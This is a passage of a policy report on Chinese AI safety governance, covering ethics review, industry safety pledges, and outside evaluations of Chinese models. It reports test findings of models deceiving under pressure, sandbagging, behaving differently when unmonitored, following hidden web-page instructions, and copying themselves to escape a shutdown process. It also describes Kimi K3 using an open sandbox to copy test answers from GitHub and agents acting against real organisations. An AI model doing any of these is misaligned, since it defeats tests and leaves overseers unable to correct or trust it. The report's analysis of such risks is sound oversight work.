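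The government has since written trial measures on ethics review specifically for AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics reprinted them in a May 2026 bulletin, next to reminders about Party discipline and misuse of public money. That institute, at least, expects its researchers to know about ethics review, just as it expects them to know the rules on official spending.

How far the review covers loss of control depends largely on how reviewers interpret "highly autonomous" and the reference to safety. A general-purpose model has no single setting, so its developer could argue that it is only a language model and that customers will decide whether to connect it to a factory. A reviewer could reply that the model can already plan and act alone for hours. The reviewer's interpretation would bring far more frontier projects under outside review, including models meant only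 for internal use.

Ethics review relies on a committee's judgement rather than a standard test. Experts can ask whether a person will be able to stop the system, and they can reject a vague answer. But two committees may ask different questions about similar models, and outsiders are unlikely to see the answers. The review would be a stronger check if committees had to include a drill in stopping the system or a test for deception in high-risk cases.

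### Why loss of control ranks below data leaks

The officials and institutes that design Chinese tests have so far given other risks priority over loss of control. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety. CAICT runs safety evaluations and helps organise companies' voluntary commitments, so its priorities can influence what developers test.

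According to Concordia AI's summary, the report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Leaks by chatbots in some industries get medium priority because the harm is relatively small but the technology is mature and leaks are likely. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence ranks lower, despite its very high potential harm, because CAICT considers the technology immature and the danger unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

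CAICT's method is reasonable for allocating inspectors this year but poor for deciding what research to start. It in effect counts the immaturity of the technology twice, because that immaturity is also one of the main reasons for thinking the danger unlikely. It also gives little weight to how long a defence takes to build. Regulators can tell a company to fix a data leak once it occurs, but if they wait for the first serious loss of control before developing a test, they may not have time to use it.

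CAICT's definition also affects the result, because it ties loss of control to general intelligence and self-awareness and lists "alignment resistance" separately among frontier risks. A current model's disabling of a shutdown script could count as alignment resistance even if the model is neither generally intelligent nor self-aware. If CAICT ranked that behaviour separately, using the incidents of 2026, it would find it hard to rate either the likelihood or the maturity of the technology as low.

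The report also finds that Chinese and foreign safety tests use overlapping methods, but foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values. The filing tests closely match this description of Chinese tests.

In July 2026 the industry ministry backed a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. A benchmark can be useful without legal force, because a low score is embarrassing and customers may ask about it. But a developer has no duty to run one unless a regulation, a regulator or a contract requires it. Even a compulsory benchmark would help assess loss of control only if its tasks gave models a chance to deceive their testers or resist being stopped.

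### A general AI law is still a plan

The simplest way to close these gaps would be a law covering the most capable models from training onwards, whether or not the public can use them. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but Concordia AI reports that later plans from the National People's Congress were vaguer and didn't suggest urgency. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 was more encouraging. It called for faster work on legislation for the healthy development of AI, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses, according to the policy digest *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

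"Healthy development" could mean a law that mostly supports the industry, as Article 20 does. As of mid-2026, a general AI law was still only planned, and the legislature usually considers a bill several times before passing it, so faster drafting doesn't mean companies will face new duties soon.

Some Chinese scholars want the law to go much further. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of two unofficial drafts of an AI law, argues that regulation should cover a system's whole life, from design to retirement. He also proposes that, once a general law is in place, the State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

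Zhou's proposed suspension power would cover internal models and unreleased weights, which filing doesn't. But the State Council could use it sensibly only if it knew what was happening inside the companies. If developers don't have to test whether a model evades shutdown, or report the result, the government may never learn that one did. A reporting duty would therefore be a more useful first step than a suspension power, and perhaps easier to pass. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars don't yet agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

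## Safety commitments the developers have signed

Voluntary pledges can cover models that China's filing rules don't, such as those a company is still training or uses only internally. Four of the five developers have signed at least one pledge on AI safety. The fifth, Moonshot, has signed neither of the two main ones. Only Zhipu has promised, in an international pledge in May 2024, to hold back a model if it can't reduce the risks enough. The Chinese pledge that Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business signed seven months later contains no such promise.

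### What Zhipu promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Zhipu. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies too, but that only Zhipu agreed.

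The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires each signatory to assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. The company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. Signatories had to publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit of February 2025.

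The commitments contain the kind of stopping rule that TC260's framework lacks, but they give companies wide discretion over when it applies. They refer to "severe risks" without listing any, so a company could set thresholds for biological weapons and none for a model that resists shutdown. They also apply only to frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A Chinese developer a few months behind the American leaders could argue that its models don't qualify.

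A signatory may also keep details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. It should still share them with trusted parties, such as its home government. Zhipu could therefore keep its commitments while giving its most important test results to Chinese officials and publishing very little.

### Whether the Chinese signatories delivered

Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. The deadline was the Paris summit, which began three days later, so they are unlikely to have expected to meet it unless they already had a framework ready. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance did not join.

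Later in 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance was patchy worldwide. That finding is now doubtful for Zhipu. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). It listed Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress, and gave OpenAI the same rating. Google DeepMind and Meta were rated slightly lower because the institute could not tell how far they had carried out their frameworks.

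Zhipu may have published something after AI Frontiers did its research, or AI Frontiers and the institute may have applied different standards. A company that is still implementing its framework hasn't strictly fulfilled the commitments, so they could both be right. The institute's ratings also need some caution because it based its top rating, which went to Anthropic and xAI, on the companies' own survey answers, which are weaker evidence than an outside check. More importantly, the word "published" doesn't show whether Zhipu set a threshold for loss of control or what would happen if a model crossed it.

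The comparison doesn't include MiniMax or 01.ai, so it gives no reason to revise the negative finding for them.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, personally signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. No corporate leader at the five American companies on the institute's list had signed, nor had anyone at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhang's signature suggests that he takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't commit Zhipu to testing or withholding any particular model.

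### Six promises from 17 companies

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) released the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, a six-part pledge with 17 signatories. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and the ministry's think tank, CAICT, runs its secretariat.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams | Name a safety leader, set up a specialist team, set "realistic" risk baselines and manage risks from development to deployment | Each company chooses its own baselines |
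| II. Testing | Have experts attack models to find faults (red-teaming) before each release or update | Priority goes to reasoning, decision-making and use in fields such as medicine and finance |
| III. Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control access to it | Mostly indirect |
| IV. Infrastructure | Run penetration tests and prepare for security incidents | Could help to contain an agent that gets out |
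| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | No duty to publish test results |
| VI. Frontier research | Study risks such as bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | The only direct reference |

Commitment VI is a promise to do research, so a company could keep it by publishing a good paper on agents that evade control and still release an agent that fails the test in that paper. Commitment II applies before every release and update, so a shutdown test would fit naturally there. But a company could satisfy it with other tests, such as checking that a medical chatbot gives reliable advice.

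None of the six promises has a deadline or a penalty for breaking it. The companies also did not say what result would make them delay a model. They did promise "appropriate" safety measures when they release models openly, which Singer notes as a difference from the Seoul commitments. This promise matters a great deal for companies like DeepSeek that publish their weights, but each company decides what is appropriate.

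Some developers are hard to recognize in the list of signatories because it uses registered company names. The English version lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", a translation of its Chinese name, and ByteDance signed through its subsidiary Volcano Engine.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | Yes |
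| Moonshot | No | No |
| ByteDance | No | Through Volcano Engine |

Volcano Engine signed the pledge, but it is unclear whether the promises on testing and safety teams also apply to the people elsewhere in ByteDance who train the models, or to the Doubao assistant. ByteDance could clarify this by stating that the pledge covers the whole company.

Five more companies had signed by July 2025, but Moonshot was not one of them. The five were Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE, which mostly make phones, network equipment or security software. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, but an investor's signature doesn't bind the companies it invests in. Outsiders therefore can't hold Moonshot to a promise under either pledge, though its absence isn't evidence that it tests less than the others.

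### A revision that dropped uncontrollable agents

A revised pledge came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that acts as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, hosted the session. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments almost unchanged and adds a seventh, on international cooperation.

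The important change is in Commitment VI, whose title now includes preventing risks "in frontier fields". Concordia AI says the new version puts slightly more emphasis on frontier safety but doesn't define the risks and no longer mentions agents or robots. The new version is weaker on loss of control. The drafters also removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements", and the new sentences cover people abusing AI in high-risk situations but not a model that disables its own shutdown script.

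The change may reflect what worried CAICT most at the time. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But loss of control also came up at the conference, where Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo in April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. Seven weeks later, TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of its own framework.

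AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round, though its absence may not have been a retreat. The revised text presents CnAISDA's members as the initiators, and CAICT released it with Tsinghua University and two other research institutes. Concordia AI describes the five new companies as joining the original 17, which include DeepSeek. Neither account suggests that DeepSeek withdrew its signature. It is safer to conclude that DeepSeek made the 2024 promises and did not visibly endorse the new wording.

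At the same conference, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a risk management framework, written with Concordia AI, that is much closer to the Seoul model. It sets red lines and early warning indicators for dangers including self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI. The laboratory hadn't signed the Seoul commitments, and its red lines don't bind the companies. But they show that Chinese specialists had usable thresholds ready when the companies released their pledge without any.

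### Disclosure and the agent pledges of 2026

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies carried out the pledge. By July, a website it had set up with the AIIA carried short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries rather generic and of little help in understanding what any particular company did. General statements like these would not qualify under the rule SemiAnalysis used to count published test results.

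CAICT also promised to follow up the revised pledge with further disclosure, testing and verification. In February 2026 it added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, which could help with that work, but it had not said when it would test for everything on the enlarged list. If CAICT made those tests part of Commitment II, the pledge would require much more of its signatories even if its wording stayed the same.

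In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on agent safety led by the AIIA. AI Safety in China doesn't name the companies or describe the terms, so any of the five developers, even Moonshot, may have signed. The agent pact of November 2026, which Alibaba and ByteDance's Douyin helped initiate, includes a circuit breaker, but its stated purpose is to address technical defects and outside attacks rather than an agent that resists being stopped.

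Such pledges are weak evidence that companies are acting on TC260's framework in particular. Neither the December 2024 pledge nor its revision refers to the framework. The industry ministry's think tank organised the pledge, whereas the CAC guides the framework. The two can look like parts of one programme because, according to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026 highlighted version 2.0 of the framework alongside the 17 companies' pledge. But the companies might well have made the same promises if TC260 had published nothing.

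### Convergence with Western companies

Singer and Alex Colville of the China Media Project disagree about what the December 2024 pledge means. Singer sees good reason to believe that the Seoul commitments directly inspired it. Some phrases are identical, and both texts promise to red-team models, disclose their abilities and limits, and set up safety organisations. He hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit, and MiniMax and 01.ai did so ten days after his article appeared.

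The Chinese pledge resembles the Seoul commitments mostly in procedure. Singer writes that both include red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the Chinese text describes testing as a way to improve performance, safety and reliability, and doesn't mention severe threats. He also acknowledges the largest difference, that the Seoul commitments are fundamentally about red lines and the Chinese pledge isn't. He explains this by saying that the government wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. That is plausible, but without red lines the pledge doesn't say when a company must hold back a model.

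Colville's view that 安全 in the pledge means political security first has little support in the text. None of the six commitments mentions socialist values, national unity or forbidden opinions. His argument from the surrounding rules is stronger. A company that promises to test its models before release already has to run the CAC's content tests, and may see little need to do more. Zhipu shows that one company can hold both ideas of safety. It signed at Seoul and regularly attends international safety meetings, yet when the China Media Project asked its model about democratisation in Taiwan, the answer was that no such process existed.

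The text of the pledge is mainly about product reliability and computer security. That focus fits neither Singer's hope of a consensus on catastrophic risks nor Colville's emphasis on politics.

More recent evidence on how companies understand safety favours Colville. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin describes conversations around the July 2026 conference in which Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, with loss of control largely absent from their priorities. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought that the meaning of 安全 was beginning to widen beyond public safety and social stability. The two accounts are compatible, because Triolo's examples come mostly from research institutes and Xi's speech, while Graylin is describing developers. Both rely on conversations and impressions,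 though, and some of the developers Graylin met were also arguing against American chip restrictions, which they said leave them with less computing power for safety tests.

Singer also argues that the pledge should be taken seriously whatever the companies believe. He says the recommendations and self-discipline pledge that the AIIA produced in 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 pledge could also lead to binding rules. To use it against loss of control, regulators would have to add the thresholds and the stopping rule, and restore the reference to uncontrollable agents that the 2025 revision removed.

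## Tests of Chinese models for loss-of-control behaviour

The fullest published tests of Chinese models for deception, self-copying and similar behaviour come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, not the companies that make the models. The laboratory has found some of this behaviour in models from all five developers, though mostly in artificial settings and sometimes in only a few dozen trials. It tested models that were already available, so its results came too late to delay their release. British and American testers have examined newer Chinese models, mainly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

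### Green, yellow and red zones

The laboratory tests models against the risk framework it published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The project's web page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four risk domains and seven subjects for evaluation. The domains differ in the source of the threat, which is a malicious outsider in misuse and the model itself in loss of control. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework uses "loss of control" for both.

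*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of threshold. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that should lead to stronger safety measures. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where a developer can deploy it as usual and keep monitoring it.

Assessors judge how close a model is to a line by considering its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that would make the harm possible. A coding model could be in the green zone when it suggests changes on a locked-down laptop and in the yellow zone when it runs a company's servers. Unlike TC260's grading scheme, the framework doesn't take the number of users into account, so an unreleased model can't get a low grade just because it has none.

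An open-weight model's deployment environment is hard to assess because anyone can download the model and use it anywhere. Tse and colleagues therefore add a fourth factor, society's resilience to the harm. They also want more cautious triggers for such models before release.

The first results, in Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), were fairly reassuring. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For deception and self-replication, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models were in the yellow. The framework implies that the developers of those models should have strengthened their safeguards, but the laboratory had no power to make them do so.

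A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), lists 13 main models. Six come from four of the five developers: Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and Qwen3-235B, and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 and Seed-OSS-36B. DeepSeek's models appear in only some of the experiments. The evaluation period ended on 31 January 2026, and the results don't cover the models these companies were promoting by the summer, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

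### Models that hide what they know

TC260 warns in version 3.0 that models may deceive their evaluators and conceal their real abilities. The laboratory has tested for both, but some of its tests address these concerns more directly than others.

In the test of honesty under pressure, the tester first asks a question neutrally to establish what the model believes. The tester then asks it again in a situation that gives the model a reason to answer differently, and finally asks whether the model was honest. About 83 percent of models gave way to the pressure, and larger or more capable models weren't reliably more honest. That is a poor result, but some of this dishonesty may have little to do with loss of control. For example, a sales chatbot that lies to a customer because its operator told it to is still obeying its operator.

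The test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has a similar limitation. The laboratory compared each model's normal score on a general knowledge exam with its score when asked to aim lower. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at underperforming, which shows that they can hide their ability on request. The cases in TC260's list are more worrying because the models performed worse after recognising that they were being tested, apparently without anyone asking them to.

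The laboratory came closer to those cases by comparing how often models complied with harmful requests in a stage presented as a monitored evaluation and in another presented as unmonitored use. Most models remained under control, but Liu and colleagues report moderate signs of deception in some advanced reasoning models. In a related experiment, models labelled their own answers as safe or unsafe, and the laboratory found no clear sign that they were cheating.

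The 2026 update also examined whether a model can become dishonest by accident. The laboratory retrained four open-weight models on ordinary data mixed with flawed medical examples. Even when only 1 percent of the examples were flawed, dishonesty on one part of the honesty test was about 30 percent higher than in the original model for Qwen3-235B and 24 percent higher for Seed-OSS-36B. Cleaner data reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

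This matters for companies that publish their models' weights. A hospital might download a model, retrain it on carelessly checked records and unknowingly make it less honest. The hospital could learn little about the new version from the original developer's safety tests. But the experiment covered only a few subjects and training methods, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of retraining.

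### Agents that learn bad habits

The laboratory's framework also covers "uncontrolled AI R&D", which it defines as a model appearing to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. This is narrower than the self-accelerating improvement that the term suggests and that TC260 describes in the preface to version 3.0. Most of the new experiments in 2026 were narrower still, testing whether agents become less safe as they store experience and collect tools, an effect that Liu and colleagues call "misevolution".

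One experiment tested agents on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each agent received a record of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. An agent might, for example, offer a refund without permission because earlier refunds had earned good feedback. Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the response was safe.

A larger experiment had 371 cases in which an agent looked for software on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and found a project containing malicious code. The agent failed if it used the project. The laboratory then repeated the experiment with an explicit safety reminder. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results, with the two memory columns averaged over the four fields.

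| Model | Without past experience | With past experience | Used malicious code | Used it despite a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 12.5 | 72.5 | 94 | 65 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 20 | 80 | 93 | 60 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 15 | 65 | 88 | 87 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 20 | 77.5 | 88 | 83 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 12.5 | 77.5 | 89 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 10 | 62.5 | 84 | 21 |
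| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 12.5 | 77.5 | 95 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 86 | 3 |

Past experience made OpenAI's and Google's models deteriorate about as much as the Chinese models. Of the 11 models in this experiment, only Claude gave no unsafe responses. Every score is a multiple of 10 percent, which suggests only ten cases per field, so differences of a few points mean little. A reminder about safety helped some models, but Kimi K2's unsafe responses in sales rose from 80 to 100 percent.

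In the malicious code tests, all the models did badly without a reminder. With one, the three American models in the table improved greatly, while the five Chinese models still used the malicious code at least 60 percent of the time. With 371 cases, the gap is too large to be due to chance. But Grok 4, from the American company xAI, still failed 70 percent of the time, so nationality alone doesn't explain the difference.

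Operators therefore gain little by telling some of these agents to be careful. This is a loss of control in the everyday sense, and it would be a serious problem in a company that lets agents install software. It doesn't show that the models deliberately disobeyed, because a model that fails to recognise malicious code will use it even if it is trying to follow the instruction to be careful.

In a smaller test of 25 cases, agents could reuse unsafe tools they had made earlier. Among the models from these developers, the lowest failure rate was 32 percent, for Doubao Seed 1.8, and the highest was 52 percent, for Seed-OSS-36B. ByteDance makes both, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its behaviour.

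The laboratory used DeepSeek's V3.2 in a different experiment, on agents that change themselves. It let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their core instructions. It then exposed agents to 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. DeepSeek's model followed the hidden instructions on seven pages with its initial file and on four with a rewritten one. For Qwen3-235B, the number fell only from 11 to 10.

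This is only limited evidence that self-modification is harmless, because all the models used a file that an agent running on another company's model, MiniMax-M2.1, had rewritten. The experiment didn't test the changes that DeepSeek's model would make to itself. Agents may also have learned caution from Moltbook, which had an unusual number of posts about security at the time. A forum full of bad advice could have made them less cautious.

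### Copying to avoid shutdown

The laboratory's self-replication test is the closest to the strong sense of loss of control. Each agent ran as a service on a computer cluster, and its job was to keep that service available. Meanwhile, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources. The laboratory recorded whether the agent noticed, planned how to counteract the losses, started at least one new copy, and finally set up a separate service that the process would not shut down. It also recorded how often the agent exceeded three copies.

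The test covered 21 model versions. The table shows how often some of them reached the last two stages and how often they made too many copies.

| Model | Started a copy | Escaped the shutdown process | More than three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 100% | 10% | 70% |
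| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |

DeepSeek-V3 had the second-highest escape rate of the 21 models, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1, from the same company, never escaped. R1 may have been worse at the task, since it detected the disappearing copies in only 40 percent of runs, whereas V3 always detected them. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning made R1 more careful, although the laboratory had found in an earlier test that reasoning models tended to be more restrained.

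Most of the other models failed less alarmingly. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, kept adding copies to the service that the automated process was shrinking, and the process kept removing them. A more capable model would be more likely to work out how to escape, so the low escape rates of 2025 models are weak evidence of how their successors will behave.

The agents had been told to keep the service running, and Liu and colleagues call the final stage "task completion". An agent could therefore get the most worrying score by doing its job well. Unlike the models in TC260's shutdown examples, the agents had not been told to shut down. They also stayed within a cluster where they already had permission to create services.

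Additional trials in the laboratory's earlier experiment give somewhat stronger evidence. Shortages of computing resources made some models less likely to copy themselves, but a threat of shutdown could make them try again even though copying was prohibited. A regulator would want to know how often this happens, because ignoring a clear prohibition is much harder to excuse as simply carrying out a task.

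The biggest gap is in the choice of models. The shutdown test included none from Zhipu, Moonshot or ByteDance, and its DeepSeek and Alibaba models were already old when the update appeared. The laboratory could fix this fairly easily by running the test on the 13 models in its main list.

### Whether the risk is growing

A one-time test can't show whether Chinese models are becoming harder to control. Concordia AI set up its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform partly to address this. The platform team's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* argues that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, and that occasional outside tests don't track changes over time.

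The platform publishes a Risk Index for each model in four domains. In a year, the highest index for loss of control rose by 50 percent, compared with 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemical risks.

These figures are cumulative maximums, the highest scores any model has reached so far, so they can never fall. They would rise even if nine new models were safer than their predecessors and a tenth set a new record. They are useful to a regulator worried about the most dangerous model available, but they are a poor guide to a typical model. An index score also isn't a probability, so a 50 percent rise doesn't mean that loss of control has become 50 percent more likely.

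Other Chinese researchers are building their own tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier-risk evaluations from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and several partner institutions. Having several tests is helpful because the methods are still immature. If two teams measure deception differently but rank the same models in a similar order, their results will be easier to trust.

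### Kimi K3 and the open sandbox

Frontier Security, a private American company, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 using software developed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and reported that the model had escaped its sandbox, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The news in August 2026 that the model had escaped a British government sandbox therefore gave a slightly misleading impression of who had tested it.

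Frontier was testing how well Kimi K3 could defend computer systems. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and that the model used the connection to find the answers on GitHub and copy them. It didn't hack any outside organisation. The press accounts describe this one case and don't say how many times Frontier ran the test, so nobody can calculate from them how often the model behaves this way. Moonshot did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

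*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the dispute the case led to over whether to blame the model's guardrails or the sandbox's configuration. Both were partly to blame. Whoever set up the environment should have closed the connection, but a model that copies the answers when it has the chance can't be trusted to respect unenforced limits. The behaviour resembles TC260's examples of models that game their tests, except that Kimi K3 didn't break into anything.

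Frontier's chief, Yaron Singer, considered Kimi K3 more worrying than the American models that had hacked real companies, because anyone can download it. The American models were either unreleased or had their safeguards deliberately lowered by testers. Singer also called Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". He is right about availability, but this incident is weak evidence of how well the model can hack, because copying an answer key takes little skill.

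The British and American governments had already tested that ability directly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, includes a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

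The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The test measured what the model can do when told to attack, so it directly concerns misuse. Loss of control would involve a model attacking without being told to, though the same skills would make both risks more dangerous.

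Chinese models' cyber skills are improving quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Chinese developers may therefore have only a few months after an incident involving an American model to check whether their own next model could do the same thing.

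AISI had a serious incident of its own that summer, which is easy to confuse with the Kimi K3 case. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so there was no sandbox to escape. China's plans for more outside testing would also need to guard against careless testers, who can cause the kind of incident that tests are meant to prevent.

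### Who asked for the tests

The developers do not appear to have commissioned Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of their models. The laboratory chose the models for variety and because they were available before its deadline. The February 2026 update lists the laboratory as the authors' only affiliation, and its acknowledgements name the laboratory's departments and Concordia AI but no model developer.

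This independence makes the results more credible, because a company couldn't suppress a bad score or choose an easier test. But the testers can't examine a model that a company uses only internally, or see what a model did during training.

Regulators don't appear to have prompted these tests either. The CAC's filing tests don't cover loss of control, and the industry ministry's benchmark does but isn't compulsory. However, the laboratory is well placed to influence Chinese standards, because Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, co-wrote the February update. If the group wanted a shutdown test for the mandatory standard on agents, it could start from the laboratory's design, but it would have to add a clear instruction to accept the shutdown and decide how many failures to allow.

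Of the Chinese developers, Zhipu has the closest known connection to the laboratory's thresholds. Three of its staff helped Concordia AI write the 2026 framework for open-weight models, which adopts the red and yellow lines, including those for loss of control, from version 2.0 of the laboratory's framework. The open-weight framework also cites TC260's advice that open-source developers should disclose risks and define prohibited uses.

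Even so, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. They may be right that publishing the weights doesn't make a model more likely to resist its operators, but it does make the consequences harder to contain, because the developer can't recall every copy.

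In the United States, outside testers have begun to examine models before the public sees them. METR, a research organisation, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. A similar examination at DeepSeek or Moonshot could include the internal models that China's filing system does not cover, and could happen early enough for a bad result to delay a release.

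## What DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba disclose and do

None of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had published a frontier safety framework by June 2026, so outsiders couldn't know what test result would make any of them hold back a model. Two months later, Zhipu did delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Alibaba took agent features offline in July, but it did so to comply with a new regulation. Less is publicly known about DeepSeek than about the other two.

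| | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frontier safety framework | None by June 2026 | None by June 2026 | None by June 2026 |
| Reported tests for deception, autonomy or self-replication | None in the model card for GLM-5.3 | Some disclosure of misaligned behaviour | Outside reviewers found little to assess |
| Stated condition for stopping or delaying a release | Only the general promise it made at Seoul | None known | None known |
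| Release staged, limited or changed for safety | GLM-5.3, because of its hacking skills | Agent features withdrawn to comply with a regulation | None known |
| Link to TC260's framework | Three of its staff helped write a document that cites it | Named in the acknowledgements of version 2.0 | None known |

### Two counts of published frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025, none of them Chinese. Nine are American, and the others are Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

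METR requires little of the policies it includes. One is Cohere's, which by METR's own count has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment. A Chinese developer could have qualified with a fairly modest document that didn't mention loss of control. The included policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and only some cover self-replication or models that deceive their developers.

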